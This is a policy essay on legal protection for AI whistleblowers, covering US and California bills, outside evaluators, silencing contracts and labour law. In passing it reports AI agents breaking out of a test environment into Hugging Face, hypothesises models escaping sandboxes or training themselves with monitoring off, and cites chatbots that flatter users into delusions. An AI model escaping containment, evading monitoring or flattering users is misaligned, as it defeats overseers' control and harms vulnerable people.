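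The bill defines an "AI security vulnerability" by the chance that somebody acquires the technology, so the term does not cover a model merely because it breaks out of a test. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders did not obtain OpenAI's model. An employee who had foreseen the break-in would therefore have had to rely on the "substantial and specific danger" wording, and to explain why an attack on a company that hosts AI models endangers public safety or national security. The danger would be easier to show if the test environment were connected to a hospital or a power grid.

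A law that counts casualties from a single incident can miss harm to minors. The Legal 500 gives the example of chatbots that flatter users and embolden their delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. These harms happen to one person at a time, so a chatbot could contribute to hundreds of deaths without any single incident involving more than 50. SB 53 also doesn't include encouraging a teenager's delusions in its list of the kinds of incident it covers.

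A rule that protects only reports of lawbreaking works best for discrimination, because federal and state law already forbid it in hiring, housing and lending. None of the statutes reliably protects employees who report bias that is unfair but legal. To be protected, an employee would have to show that the bias also endangered health or safety, as it might in a system that decides which patients to treat first.

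The warning about reckless pace fails because of the word "specific". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears most such cases from government employees explained how to read "substantial and specific danger". A danger is more specific if the harm is likely and could happen soon, while the severity of the harm bears on whether the danger is substantial. A worker therefore cannot make a speculative danger specific by pointing out that the harm would be enormous. This fits badly with the argument from the stakes of advanced AI, which gives great weight to a small chance of immense harm.

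An employee could often make the general warning specific. "The company plans to let a model run its own training next month with the monitoring switched off" describes a particular danger with a date, and an official could check it. A law can reasonably push people towards warnings like this. But some researchers object to the whole enterprise and have no particular lapse to report. A confidential channel to a regulator would do little for them. They mostly need the freedom to criticise the company in public.

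### How broad the terms should be

Employers have reason to worry that broad terms will protect mere opinion and lead to lawsuits. Almost any product has some danger, so an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could send an agency a memo about one and then claim retaliation. This objection applies especially to the federal bill's coverage of any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. Read literally, that includes unpaid overtime on a team that builds chatbots.

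The bill does put some limits on which warnings it protects. It covers people for "providing information", and a bare opinion about where AI is heading contains very little information. The person's belief must also be reasonable, which is harder to show for an AI expert who ignored obvious contrary evidence than for a layperson. Courts have interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that they have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Teresa Chambers, who brought the case on that phrase, lost her job as chief of the United States Park Police after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe, and she eventually won it back.

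Narrow terms cause litigation too. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint by the senators who wrote the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a public company. Workers still filed cases under the narrow definition, but many of those cases became arguments about who counted as an employee and did not establish whether anyone had committed fraud. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

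Instead of narrowing the whole bill, Congress could solve the overtime problem more simply by deleting "committed during" and keeping "related to", so that the violation has to be connected to the technology.

The opposite complaint is that a catastrophic threshold leaves out too much. Besides present harms such as biased hiring, it can exclude early warnings of the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. A tester who finds a hole in a test environment doesn't know what a model will do after it gets out, or whether it will reach an empty server or a water company. SB 53 requires a reasonable belief about what could happen rather than certainty, but a cautious employee may still hesitate to claim that a software fault could kill 51 people. Sayidali and colleagues consider the federal standard "considerably broader" and better suited to such uncertainty.

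A high threshold makes more sense for reports companies must file than for those employees choose to make. If every minor fault triggered a mandatory report, the state would have to read thousands of them and might miss the important ones. Protecting employees who report voluntarily creates far less paperwork, and officials can set aside trivial reports. A legislature can therefore keep a threshold of catastrophic risk for companies' duties and protect workers who report a "substantial and specific danger." California used nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk for both.

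The lawbreaking part of the federal bill also leaves out state law. An "AI violation" must breach federal law, so that part would not protect a researcher who reports that a developer is breaking SB 53. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover state laws on AI too, since states have been legislating faster than Congress. They concede that a federal right to report violations of state law adds legal complications, so they limit their proposal to state laws about AI. They also want to protect workers who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. New York already protects workers who refuse.

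### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger. The AI bill protects reports of a *failure to appropriately respond* to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues call this language unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to remove it.

They make three arguments. First, the whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, while the 1989 law requires showing only the danger. Second, no statute or court has settled what an "appropriate" response is, so workers and their lawyers would face years of uncertainty. Third, a company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker had nothing to report.

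The argument about the double burden is somewhat overstated. The bill protects a worker who reasonably believes that conduct amounts to an AI violation, so the worker need not prove that the response to a hazard was inadequate. But the worker still needs a reasonable belief that it was, and an engineer who found a hazard may not know whether managers fixed it or decided to do nothing.

The wording causes its worst problem when the worker is the first to notice a danger. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model can get out of its test environment and immediately tells her manager, who dismisses her on Tuesday. When she reported the danger, the company had not failed to respond to anything, because it didn't know. Read literally, the bill might not protect her, though it might protect the next person to report the same danger. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps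 by treating the careless design of the test as the failure, but the tester could not count on that when deciding whether to speak.

The phrase has two reasonable purposes, but Congress can serve both without it. Frontier developers deliberately look for dangerous capabilities, and a company that finds one and handles it well has done what the public would want, so a senator might reasonably hesitate to call its conduct a "violation". The phrase may also encourage workers to give their employer a chance to fix things. Gitau and colleagues allow that it may have been "a benign drafting choice". Congress could instead list a substantial and specific danger as a separate subject of protected reports, alongside AI violations, so that workers could describe a hazard without accusing the company of anything.

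### Where the federal proposals stand

Congress has had plenty of time to change the bill's wording. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. A companion bill soon followed in the House, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. That June, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill, as Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

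The bill had still not passed a year later, so in June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered what Sayidali and colleagues call "nearly identical protections" as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors.

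In September 2026, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's bill may have been one of them, and it was still pending on 5 November.

*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October, before the bill had become law, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. The bill would protect workers who assist a federal investigation into an AI violation. Without it, employees at both companies have to decide how much to help while relying on older laws that may not apply.

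The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of Grassley's AI bill would have to reintroduce it. Their last chance to pass it before then is as part of the defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill's contents in November, when Lau and colleagues described a push to use it for restrictions on chip exports to China. The AI bill's sponsors are evenly split between the parties, which should help its chances under the new majorities.

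The main rival to Grassley's bill is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page House draft by Obernolte and Trahan that has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues regard the draft as progress only "to an extent" and consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so the two efforts overlap more than they compete.

The draft's size has slowed it down. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its drafters split it up because as many as eight committees could otherwise have claimed jurisdiction over it. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for the most powerful models went into a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and a possible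 vote on a combined package in December.

The draft could also make some workers worse off, because for three years it would override state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Congress displaced SB 53 and passed a weaker whistleblower clause, researchers in California would lose protection they have now.

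If federal law displaced state AI laws, a carve-out for state whistleblower laws would help. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to congressional offices contains one, according to a statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, which Zvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. But much of SB 53's value to a whistleblower is the right to report breaches of the duties it places on developers, and if federal law displaced those duties, there would be little left to report. The federal law would need its own duties for developers and a whistleblower clause that covers breaches of them.

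### Employees, former staff and contractors

The federal bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. A company can't dismiss former staff, but it can still sue them, warn other employers against them or interfere with their shares, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit agreements. The bill therefore also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". At least eight of the thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter had already left the company they were best placed to criticise.

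SB 53 protects far fewer people. It defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition does not mention contractors or former staff. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had limited who was eligible. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks.

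An engineer who maintains the computers on which a developer trains its models might notice that somebody has deleted the records of a test for dangerous capabilities. If she warns California's attorney general that the model may be catastrophically dangerous, SB 53 does not protect her, because safety is not part of her job. The state's general statute might still protect her if the deletion made the company's public statements false, because she would then be reporting a violation of law. If the deletion was alarming but legal, probably neither law would protect her.

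The requirement of a reasonable belief already excludes uninformed complaints, because it protects a warning only if a person with the same knowledge could have believed it. A law therefore does not need to restrict protection to risk staff for that purpose. Such a restriction would also let companies influence who is protected, since they write the job descriptions. If a developer assigned responsibility for risk to a team of ten, only those ten would be protected when they warned about dangerous but legal conduct, whatever its other employees had seen.

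The better approach is to cover anyone who learned of the danger through their work, and to consider their expertise when judging whether their belief was reasonable.

### People whose job is to warn

Safety testers raise a different problem because giving warnings is their job. Lawyers call reports that people make as part of their job "duty speech", and American courts have often given it less protection than other speech.

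The best-known case is *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo questioning the accuracy of an affidavit that police had used to get a search warrant, and he claimed that his superiors punished him for it. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. The ruling does not apply to private companies, but some courts have used similar reasoning when interpreting employment statutes. They have held that a manager whose job is to handle complaints must step outside that role for a report to be protected.

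Such a rule would produce odd results at an AI company. It might protect a receptionist who told the chief executive that a model was unsafe, but not the tester who had measured the danger.

The appeals court for federal whistleblower cases had denied protection to reports that federal employees made in the normal course of their duties, and Congress reversed that exclusion in 2012. California's general whistleblower statute applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53 does not repeat those words, but it covers only people responsible for risk, so it would protect almost no reports if a court excluded those made as part of the job.

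The federal AI bill does not mention job duties. It protects "any lawful act" of providing information, including to a supervisor, which is most naturally read to include a tester's routine report. In 2010 the Labor Department's review board refused to read an exception for speech that is part of an employee's job into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has similar wording. But courts have added such exceptions to statutes that did not contain them. Adding California's dozen or so words on job duties to the bill would settle the question with little downside.

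The serious objection to protecting reports that testers make as part of their job is that a tester may file a critical one every week. If each report is protected, a company that dismisses a careless tester will always do so shortly after a protected report. Congress anticipated this problem in government, where employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also show that the agency acted in reprisal. A similar rule for AI testers would be defensible, but it would put the heaviest burden on the people with the best evidence. A law that left out reports made as part of the job would also leave out people like Tomek Korbak, who says that talking to METR was his job.

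### Outside evaluators and academic testers

Some of the people best placed to notice that a developer is misreporting its test results work for outside organisations. Companies give these organisations access to unreleased models, often through an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at such an organisation is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, so on a plain reading the federal bill doesn't protect that researcher against the developer.

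The bill would still give the researcher some protection, because it forbids an employer to punish a worker for reporting an AI violation to the authorities, even if another organisation committed the violation. An evaluation organisation that dismissed a researcher for reporting a developer to a regulator would therefore be breaking the law. But the organisation's motive would probably be fear of losing access, and the bill does not stop the developer from withdrawing access, refusing to work with that researcher or suing. Even the protection against the researcher's own employer might fail if the researcher raised the concern with the developer's safety team, because the bill covers internal reports only within the organisation that pays the worker.

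Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone whom an employer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also widen "employer" to include any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract. They would let "person" include organisations, so that an evaluation organisation could bring a claim itself.

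They rely on two precedents. A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of a public company's private contractors. These show that Congress and the courts have been willing to protect people who work for contractors, but they help less with the evaluator's main problem. The plaintiffs in *Lawson* were suing their own employers, private firms that managed mutual funds, whereas an evaluator needs protection from a powerful company that has never employed her. A right to reinstatement and back pay is of little use against such a company. A statute would have to address the penalties that a developer can impose, such as lawsuits, blacklisting and pressure on the evaluator's employer.

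Many academic testers have only an ordinary user's account. A company's terms of service may forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, but testers often have to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. The company can close their accounts, and they may also worry about claims under computer-crime or copyright law. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the accounts of Reid Southen, a film artist who was testing whether the generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films.

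In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep abusers from posing as researchers, independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or companies could give reasons for each suspension and hear appeals.

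The proposal adapts a practice from computer security, where many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. It protects the research itself, whereas whistleblower law protects the report that comes afterwards. A tester needs both, because someone who loses access halfway through has no findings to report. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and the promise does not bind anyone else. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. That policy does not stop private lawsuits, and it may not cover tests for bias or dangerous advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. To make the safe harbour dependable, a legislature would have to create a defence that researchers could use in court.

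### Whether companies would grant less access

Covering evaluators could backfire because developers in the United States still give access to unreleased models mostly voluntarily. A developer that feared reports to regulators could refuse access, offer a more limited version of the model, or choose evaluators who rarely complain.

An example with invented figures shows how much companies would have to cut evaluators' access for legal protection to do more harm than good. Suppose half of the good that evaluators do comes from developers fixing the problems they find, and half from evaluators warning officials when a developer does not. Suppose also that legal protection raises the share of evaluators who give such warnings from 60% to 90%. The value of the warnings then rises by half and the total value of evaluation by a quarter, so protection would do net harm only if companies cut access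 by more than a fifth. If only a tenth of the good comes from warning officials, the total rises by 5%, and a cut in access of about 5% would cancel the gain.

The true figures are unknown. At present evaluators probably improve safety mostly by working with developers, since few officials are equipped to act on a technical warning, so even a modest loss of access could outweigh the benefit of legal protection. This is a reason to begin with the protections that burden honest developers least. A law could stop developers from suing or blacklisting an evaluator for a confidential report to an authority, while leaving them free to decide whom to invite next time. Evaluators could still lose future work, which may be what they fear most.

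Mandatory audits would largely remove this dilemma. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require developers of frontier models to undergo review by independent verification organisations. Developers could then no longer respond to whistleblower protection by refusing all auditors, though they could still look for a compliant one. A bill that requires audits is therefore the natural place to give evaluators full protection, including a ban on replacing an auditor because of what its staff reported.

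## Public criticism that reveals no company secrets

A researcher who thinks her company is building self-improving AI recklessly fast may want to publish an essay saying so, based on her own judgement and public facts, without losing her job.

Whistleblower statutes will rarely help her, because they generally protect people who take a warning to somebody with the power to act on it, rather than people who publish an essay. The U.S. Senate bill protects reports to regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but it does not mention journalists or the public. SB 53 and California's general whistleblower statute have similar lists. Gitau and colleagues say that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That is close to true for private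 companies, but the Whistleblower Protection Act can protect government employees who talk to the press, as Teresa Chambers did.

Legislators use these lists because requiring people to go to an official discourages idle complaints without a court having to judge how valuable each remark was. Public critics therefore depend on limits to what contracts may forbid, on promises that companies have made, and on labour and employment laws that legislatures wrote for other disputes.

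### Voiding silencing clauses or banning them

The federal bill bars contracts from waiving or altering the rights it creates. It doesn't name non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, but Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, reads the provision as overriding non-disclosure agreements. Such contracts were one of the sponsors' main reasons for the bill. The sponsors complained in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements had "a chilling effect" on people who wanted to go to the government.

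The provision does little about that effect, because it helps only people who have already spoken. Suppose an engineer signs a severance agreement promising never to criticise the company or discuss its work. A year later she considers telling a congressional committee about a danger that the company ignored. Under the bill, the company could not enforce the promise against her for that report. But she could rely on this only if she knew about the bill, decided that what she saw met its definitions, and accepted the risk of a lawsuit in which she might have to prove it. The company can legally leave the clause in its standard contract, where it can still deter her from speaking.

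Securities regulators dealt with this problem by limiting how confidentiality agreements can be enforced. Rule 21F-17, which eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* reproduces, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. That includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

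The SEC first used the rule against a confidentiality agreement in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid a $130,000 penalty, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, published by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss them without its lawyers' permission. The SEC penalised KBR for the wording alone, as it knew of no employee whom the promise had stopped from reporting.

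The SEC has since read the rule broadly. Mondaq's *Has the SEC Put the Proverbial Horse Before the Cart* describes a settled case in which an employer made separation pay conditional on a statement that the employee had filed no complaint with any federal agency. The statement concerned only the past, so on its face it did not forbid anything, but an employee who had already complained would have had to lie or give up the money.

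Gitau and colleagues want a similar ban in the AI bill. It would forbid employers from imposing, maintaining or threatening to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected report. The company would have to change its standard contract before the engineer saw it, and she would read in it that she may talk to Congress. An agency could act on a copy of the contract without her having to risk anything. California's SB 53 already forbids developers from adopting a policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making the reports the act protects.

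Employers could fairly object that a test of what people might "reasonably" understand punishes clumsy drafting as well as intimidation. The Labor Department could solve most of this problem by publishing a standard exception that companies can copy into their contracts. Congress should also write the ban into the statute and name the agency that enforces it. Critics have argued that the SEC exceeded its authority in adopting Rule 21F-17, although National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17* reports that a federal court in New York rejected the argument.

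But neither approach protects the researcher with the essay. The SEC's rule covers communication with the SEC, and the proposed ban would cover only the reports that the AI bill protects. A company could comply by adding one sentence that permits reports to the government, and still forbid its former staff for life from criticising it in a newspaper. Protecting that kind of speech requires a separate ban on clauses that forbid criticism over safety.

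| Situation of the engineer | Clause void after a protected report | Ban on clauses that impede protected reports | Ban on clauses against safety criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is deciding whether to tell Congress | Her contract still appears to forbid it | Her contract has to allow it | Her contract may still forbid it as a breach of confidentiality |
| She has told Congress and the company threatens to sue | She has a defence | She has a defence, and the threat is itself unlawful | She has a defence only if she revealed nothing confidential |
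| She wants to publish an opinion | No help | No help | The company may not ask her to promise silence |

In 2016 Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms in standard contracts that stop customers from posting honest reviews and makes it unlawful to offer a contract containing them. Since 2022, California has restricted non-disparagement clauses that stop workers from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. A similar law for AI could bar employers from asking workers to promise not to voice opinions about the safety of the company's systems or repeat facts that are already lawfully public. Defamation and trade secret laws would still apply.

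Letting departing employees sell their silence for a fair price, as some people prefer, makes sense in a private quarrel, where both sides may want to stop talking about each other. But when the silence is about a danger to the public, the people who lose most from it have no part in the deal. A ban on buying silence about safety would leave most severance deals alone, though it would complicate settlements with people who say they were fired for raising safety concerns. Those settlements could keep the sum secret and still let people talk about the danger.

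### What companies have promised

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in May 2024 led people to ask about its competitors. That July, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He added that people who had signed such terms were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, recounts these changes and shows how hard they are to check from outside. It cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements. Only five have publicly disclosed that the company released them.

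Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared such documents from twelve companies and found that only Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage staff, candidates or former staff from "publicly raising safety concerns". For the researcher with the essay, this promise offers more than anything in the federal bill. But Anthropic can revise it. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, the company released a third version of the policy, which removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. A former employee who relies on the promise should check that the current version still contains it, and preferably get it written into her contract.

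OpenAI has published more about internal reporting. Its Raising Concerns Policy, which it made public in 2024 and expanded in January 2026, explains how employees can raise issues, prohibits retaliation and confirms that they may report to government agencies. The company also runs an anonymous hotline. AIWI's main criticisms are that the ban on retaliation may not be legally binding, and that it is unclear whether the people who handle complaints are independent of executives, lawyers and human resources. These points matter to someone who reports internally, but a policy on reporting channels may not cover people who criticize the company publicly.

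Outside assessments rate the same company very differently, depending on what they count. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, 90% for their commitments on speaking up, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others got 10% or less. OpenAI lost marks because its safety framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate, although the separate policy does promise that. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a score for whether companies have made clear that their contracts cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. xAI does well only on the first measure because it promises to protect people who report to government agencies but has published nothing about its contracts. Both assessments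 are based on documents, so a high score is weak evidence of how a company treats an employee who embarrasses it.

Neither of these scores covers the review of research papers, which is how many researchers would naturally publish a criticism. Companies normally approve papers before their staff submit them, and they need to, because a paper can give away trade secrets or a patentable idea. But they can also use this review to suppress unwelcome conclusions. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. To make its review more credible, a company could commit to giving written reasons when it blocks a paper, and to blocking safety papers only to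 protect confidential or hazardous information. Stelling and colleagues also found that none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

### Protection for employees who act together

The strongest existing protection for public criticism in the United States is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It gives most private-sector employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Employers may not dismiss them for exercising this right, but researchers must meet several conditions to rely on it.

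The activity must involve a group. Two employees are enough. The National Labor Relations Board, which administers the act, also counts one person who speaks for colleagues or tries to get them to act together. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which has urged AI staff to organise, suggests that two people standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would qualify. A researcher who posts a personal opinion without consulting anyone would not qualify.

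To be protected, the criticism must also relate to working conditions. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that employees may pursue their interests outside the workplace, for example by appealing to legislators, but that at some point the connection to their interests as employees becomes too remote. Many safety demands are fairly closely connected to those interests. Astral Codex Ten lists the staffing of safety teams, auditing requirements and protection for whistleblowers, and adds that AI able to improve itself would threaten researchers' own jobs. Arguing that human extinction would be bad for working conditions probably isn't enough, because by the blog's account a general disaster counts only if it would harm working conditions more than it harmed everything else.

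The act does not protect supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. The courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. Coverage depends on a person's duties more than their job title, so a "lead" who mainly does research may still be covered. But someone who runs a safety team of twenty probably isn't, and her criticism may carry the most weight.

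Finally, employees can lose protection by being disloyal. In a 1953 case usually called *Jefferson Standard*, technicians in a pay dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes and did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal. Employees can also lose protection when they do mention the dispute. Workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the shops' owner could dismiss them because the posters' attack on the product was so damaging.

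This last case is awkward for AI researchers, because a safety warning is nearly always an attack on the product. Researchers are safest when they tie their criticism to a demand about their work. Suppose five testers publish a statement saying that management has halved their team and expects them to approve a new model within a week, and demanding that the lost posts be restored. They are probably protected if the facts are true and already public. They are probably not protected if they write only that nobody should trust the company's models, because they have then attacked its business without identifying any dispute about their work.

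The act can also apply to contracts that silence employees. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement with sweeping non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. Rule 21F-17 likewise makes the offer itself unlawful, but the Board's ruling extends to public statements about working conditions. The ruling does not help supervisors, and Boards with new majorities often reverse their predecessors, so it would be unwise to rely on it instead of passing a statute.

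Enforcement is also fairly weak. Employees cannot sue under these provisions. They have six months to file a charge, and the Board's general counsel decides whether to pursue it. The law protects strikes over working conditions, but the company may hire permanent replacements. The company can dismiss people who strike over a safety issue unrelated to their work.

### Protection for individuals under state law

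California law gives some protection to people who speak alone, and most of the largest American AI developers have their headquarters in the state. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or to threaten them with dismissal over political action. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1979 that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as supporting a party or candidate. An Anthropic researcher who spends her weekends campaigning for mandatory audits, or for a law that would pause AI development, therefore has a good claim if Anthropic dismisses her for it. The sections protect her even if she acts alone, and unlike the federal labour act, they make no exception for supervisors.

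The law is less clear when the political cause is also a complaint about the employer. "Congress should require outside audits" is clearly political speech. "My employer's testing is a sham" might also be, if it is part of a campaign for audits, but the company would answer that it acted to protect its business rather than to control anyone's politics. Some courts have also required evidence of a rule or policy, and a single dismissal may not be enough to show one. Another section of the Labor Code lets individual employees disclose information about their working conditions, as long as they reveal no trade secrets or other proprietary information.

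Connecticut has a more direct rule, which makes private employers liable if they discipline or dismiss an employee for exercising free-speech rights that the US Constitution protects against the government. The employee loses this protection if the speech substantially interferes with her job performance or her working relationship with the employer. This is probably the best model available for a legislature that wants to protect individual critics, because it covers opinions and still gives the company a defence. A version for AI could be limited to statements about safety.

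### What companies tolerated in 2026

Several AI researchers publicly criticised their companies in 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He worried about what Anthropic would do as the pressure to win increased, but he did not accuse it of a specific lapse and said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors.

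The response from people who still worked at Anthropic is better evidence of tolerance. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also quotes him saying that the company did not yet have a plan for solving alignment for superintelligence. At many companies, a manager who said that the product might kill everyone would expect to lose his job. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reported that Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, also supported Coxon "in a personal capacity".

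Both men, however, said something that Anthropic's own leaders have said. Hubinger added that current models do not threaten extinction and that the company was "trying its best". Neither man publicly opposed a particular release that management wanted, which would have been a harder test.

David Robinson came closer to attacking his employer directly, but he had already left. He had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* describes his two proposals. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and he wanted new science to ensure, before anyone builds more capable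 models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and that it paused training when it needed to slow down. Companies ought to answer critics this way. The change in OpenAI's exit contracts since 2024 may have made the essay easier to publish.

These cases suggest that former staff can now criticise the leading American developers in general terms without much fear of a lawsuit. They are much weaker evidence about current staff, because people who decided to keep quiet don't appear in the news. Both Coxon and Robinson resigned before making their criticisms. If the only safe way to object is to leave, the company loses the people most likely to notice the next problem.

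### Loyalty and bargaining power

Employers have a legitimate interest in loyalty beyond avoiding embarrassment. A company cannot easily keep a spokesman who publicly contradicts it, or a manager whose team no longer believes he supports the work. Public criticism can also make employees less candid with each other. Coxon told WIRED that "endgame" and "crunch time" were literal quotes from his Anthropic colleagues. He revealed no technical secret by repeating them, and the public has an interest in knowing how AI researchers talk about their work. But colleagues who expect to be quoted in the press may stop voicing their fears at work, where someone might have acted on them.

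A law can take account of this without letting companies fire every critic. It could let an employer move someone out of a role that depends on speaking for the company, and leave knowingly false statements unprotected. It could also let companies discipline people who quote private conversations that reveal no danger. The employer should have to show actual harm to the person's work or working relationships, as in Connecticut. If bad publicity alone were enough, employees would lose protection whenever their criticism was persuasive.

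Astral Codex Ten argues that top AI researchers barely need legal protection because good ones are worth tens of millions of dollars and are nearly irreplaceable. By its account, a company will negotiate if a dozen of them threaten to leave, and firing them would be a public relations disaster. OpenAI's history supports this. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to quit after the board removed Sam Altman, and he returned as chief executive within days.

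But in that case nearly the whole company acted together, in support of a popular chief executive and with a job offer from Microsoft. A lone critic has far less power, and so do policy staff, contractors, junior engineers and people whose visas depend on their employer. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 despite their scarcity, which Astral Codex Ten itself cites as a reason to organise. Legal protection is also most useful at the start, when a handful of employees are trying to find out whether others agree and the company could still replace them all.

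The blog also warns researchers to act soon, because self-improving AI could start making them obsolete as early as next year. If that is even roughly right, they will lose their bargaining power just as the systems they worry about become more dangerous, though a statute would still protect any researchers who remained.

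## Disclosing confidential information to authorities, outside experts and the public

A researcher can usually say that her company is moving too fast without revealing a secret, but she usually can't report a particular hazard without doing so, because her evidence is a test result, an internal message or a description of how a safeguard failed. If she discloses that evidence, her legal protection depends largely on whom she tells.

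### Reports inside the company

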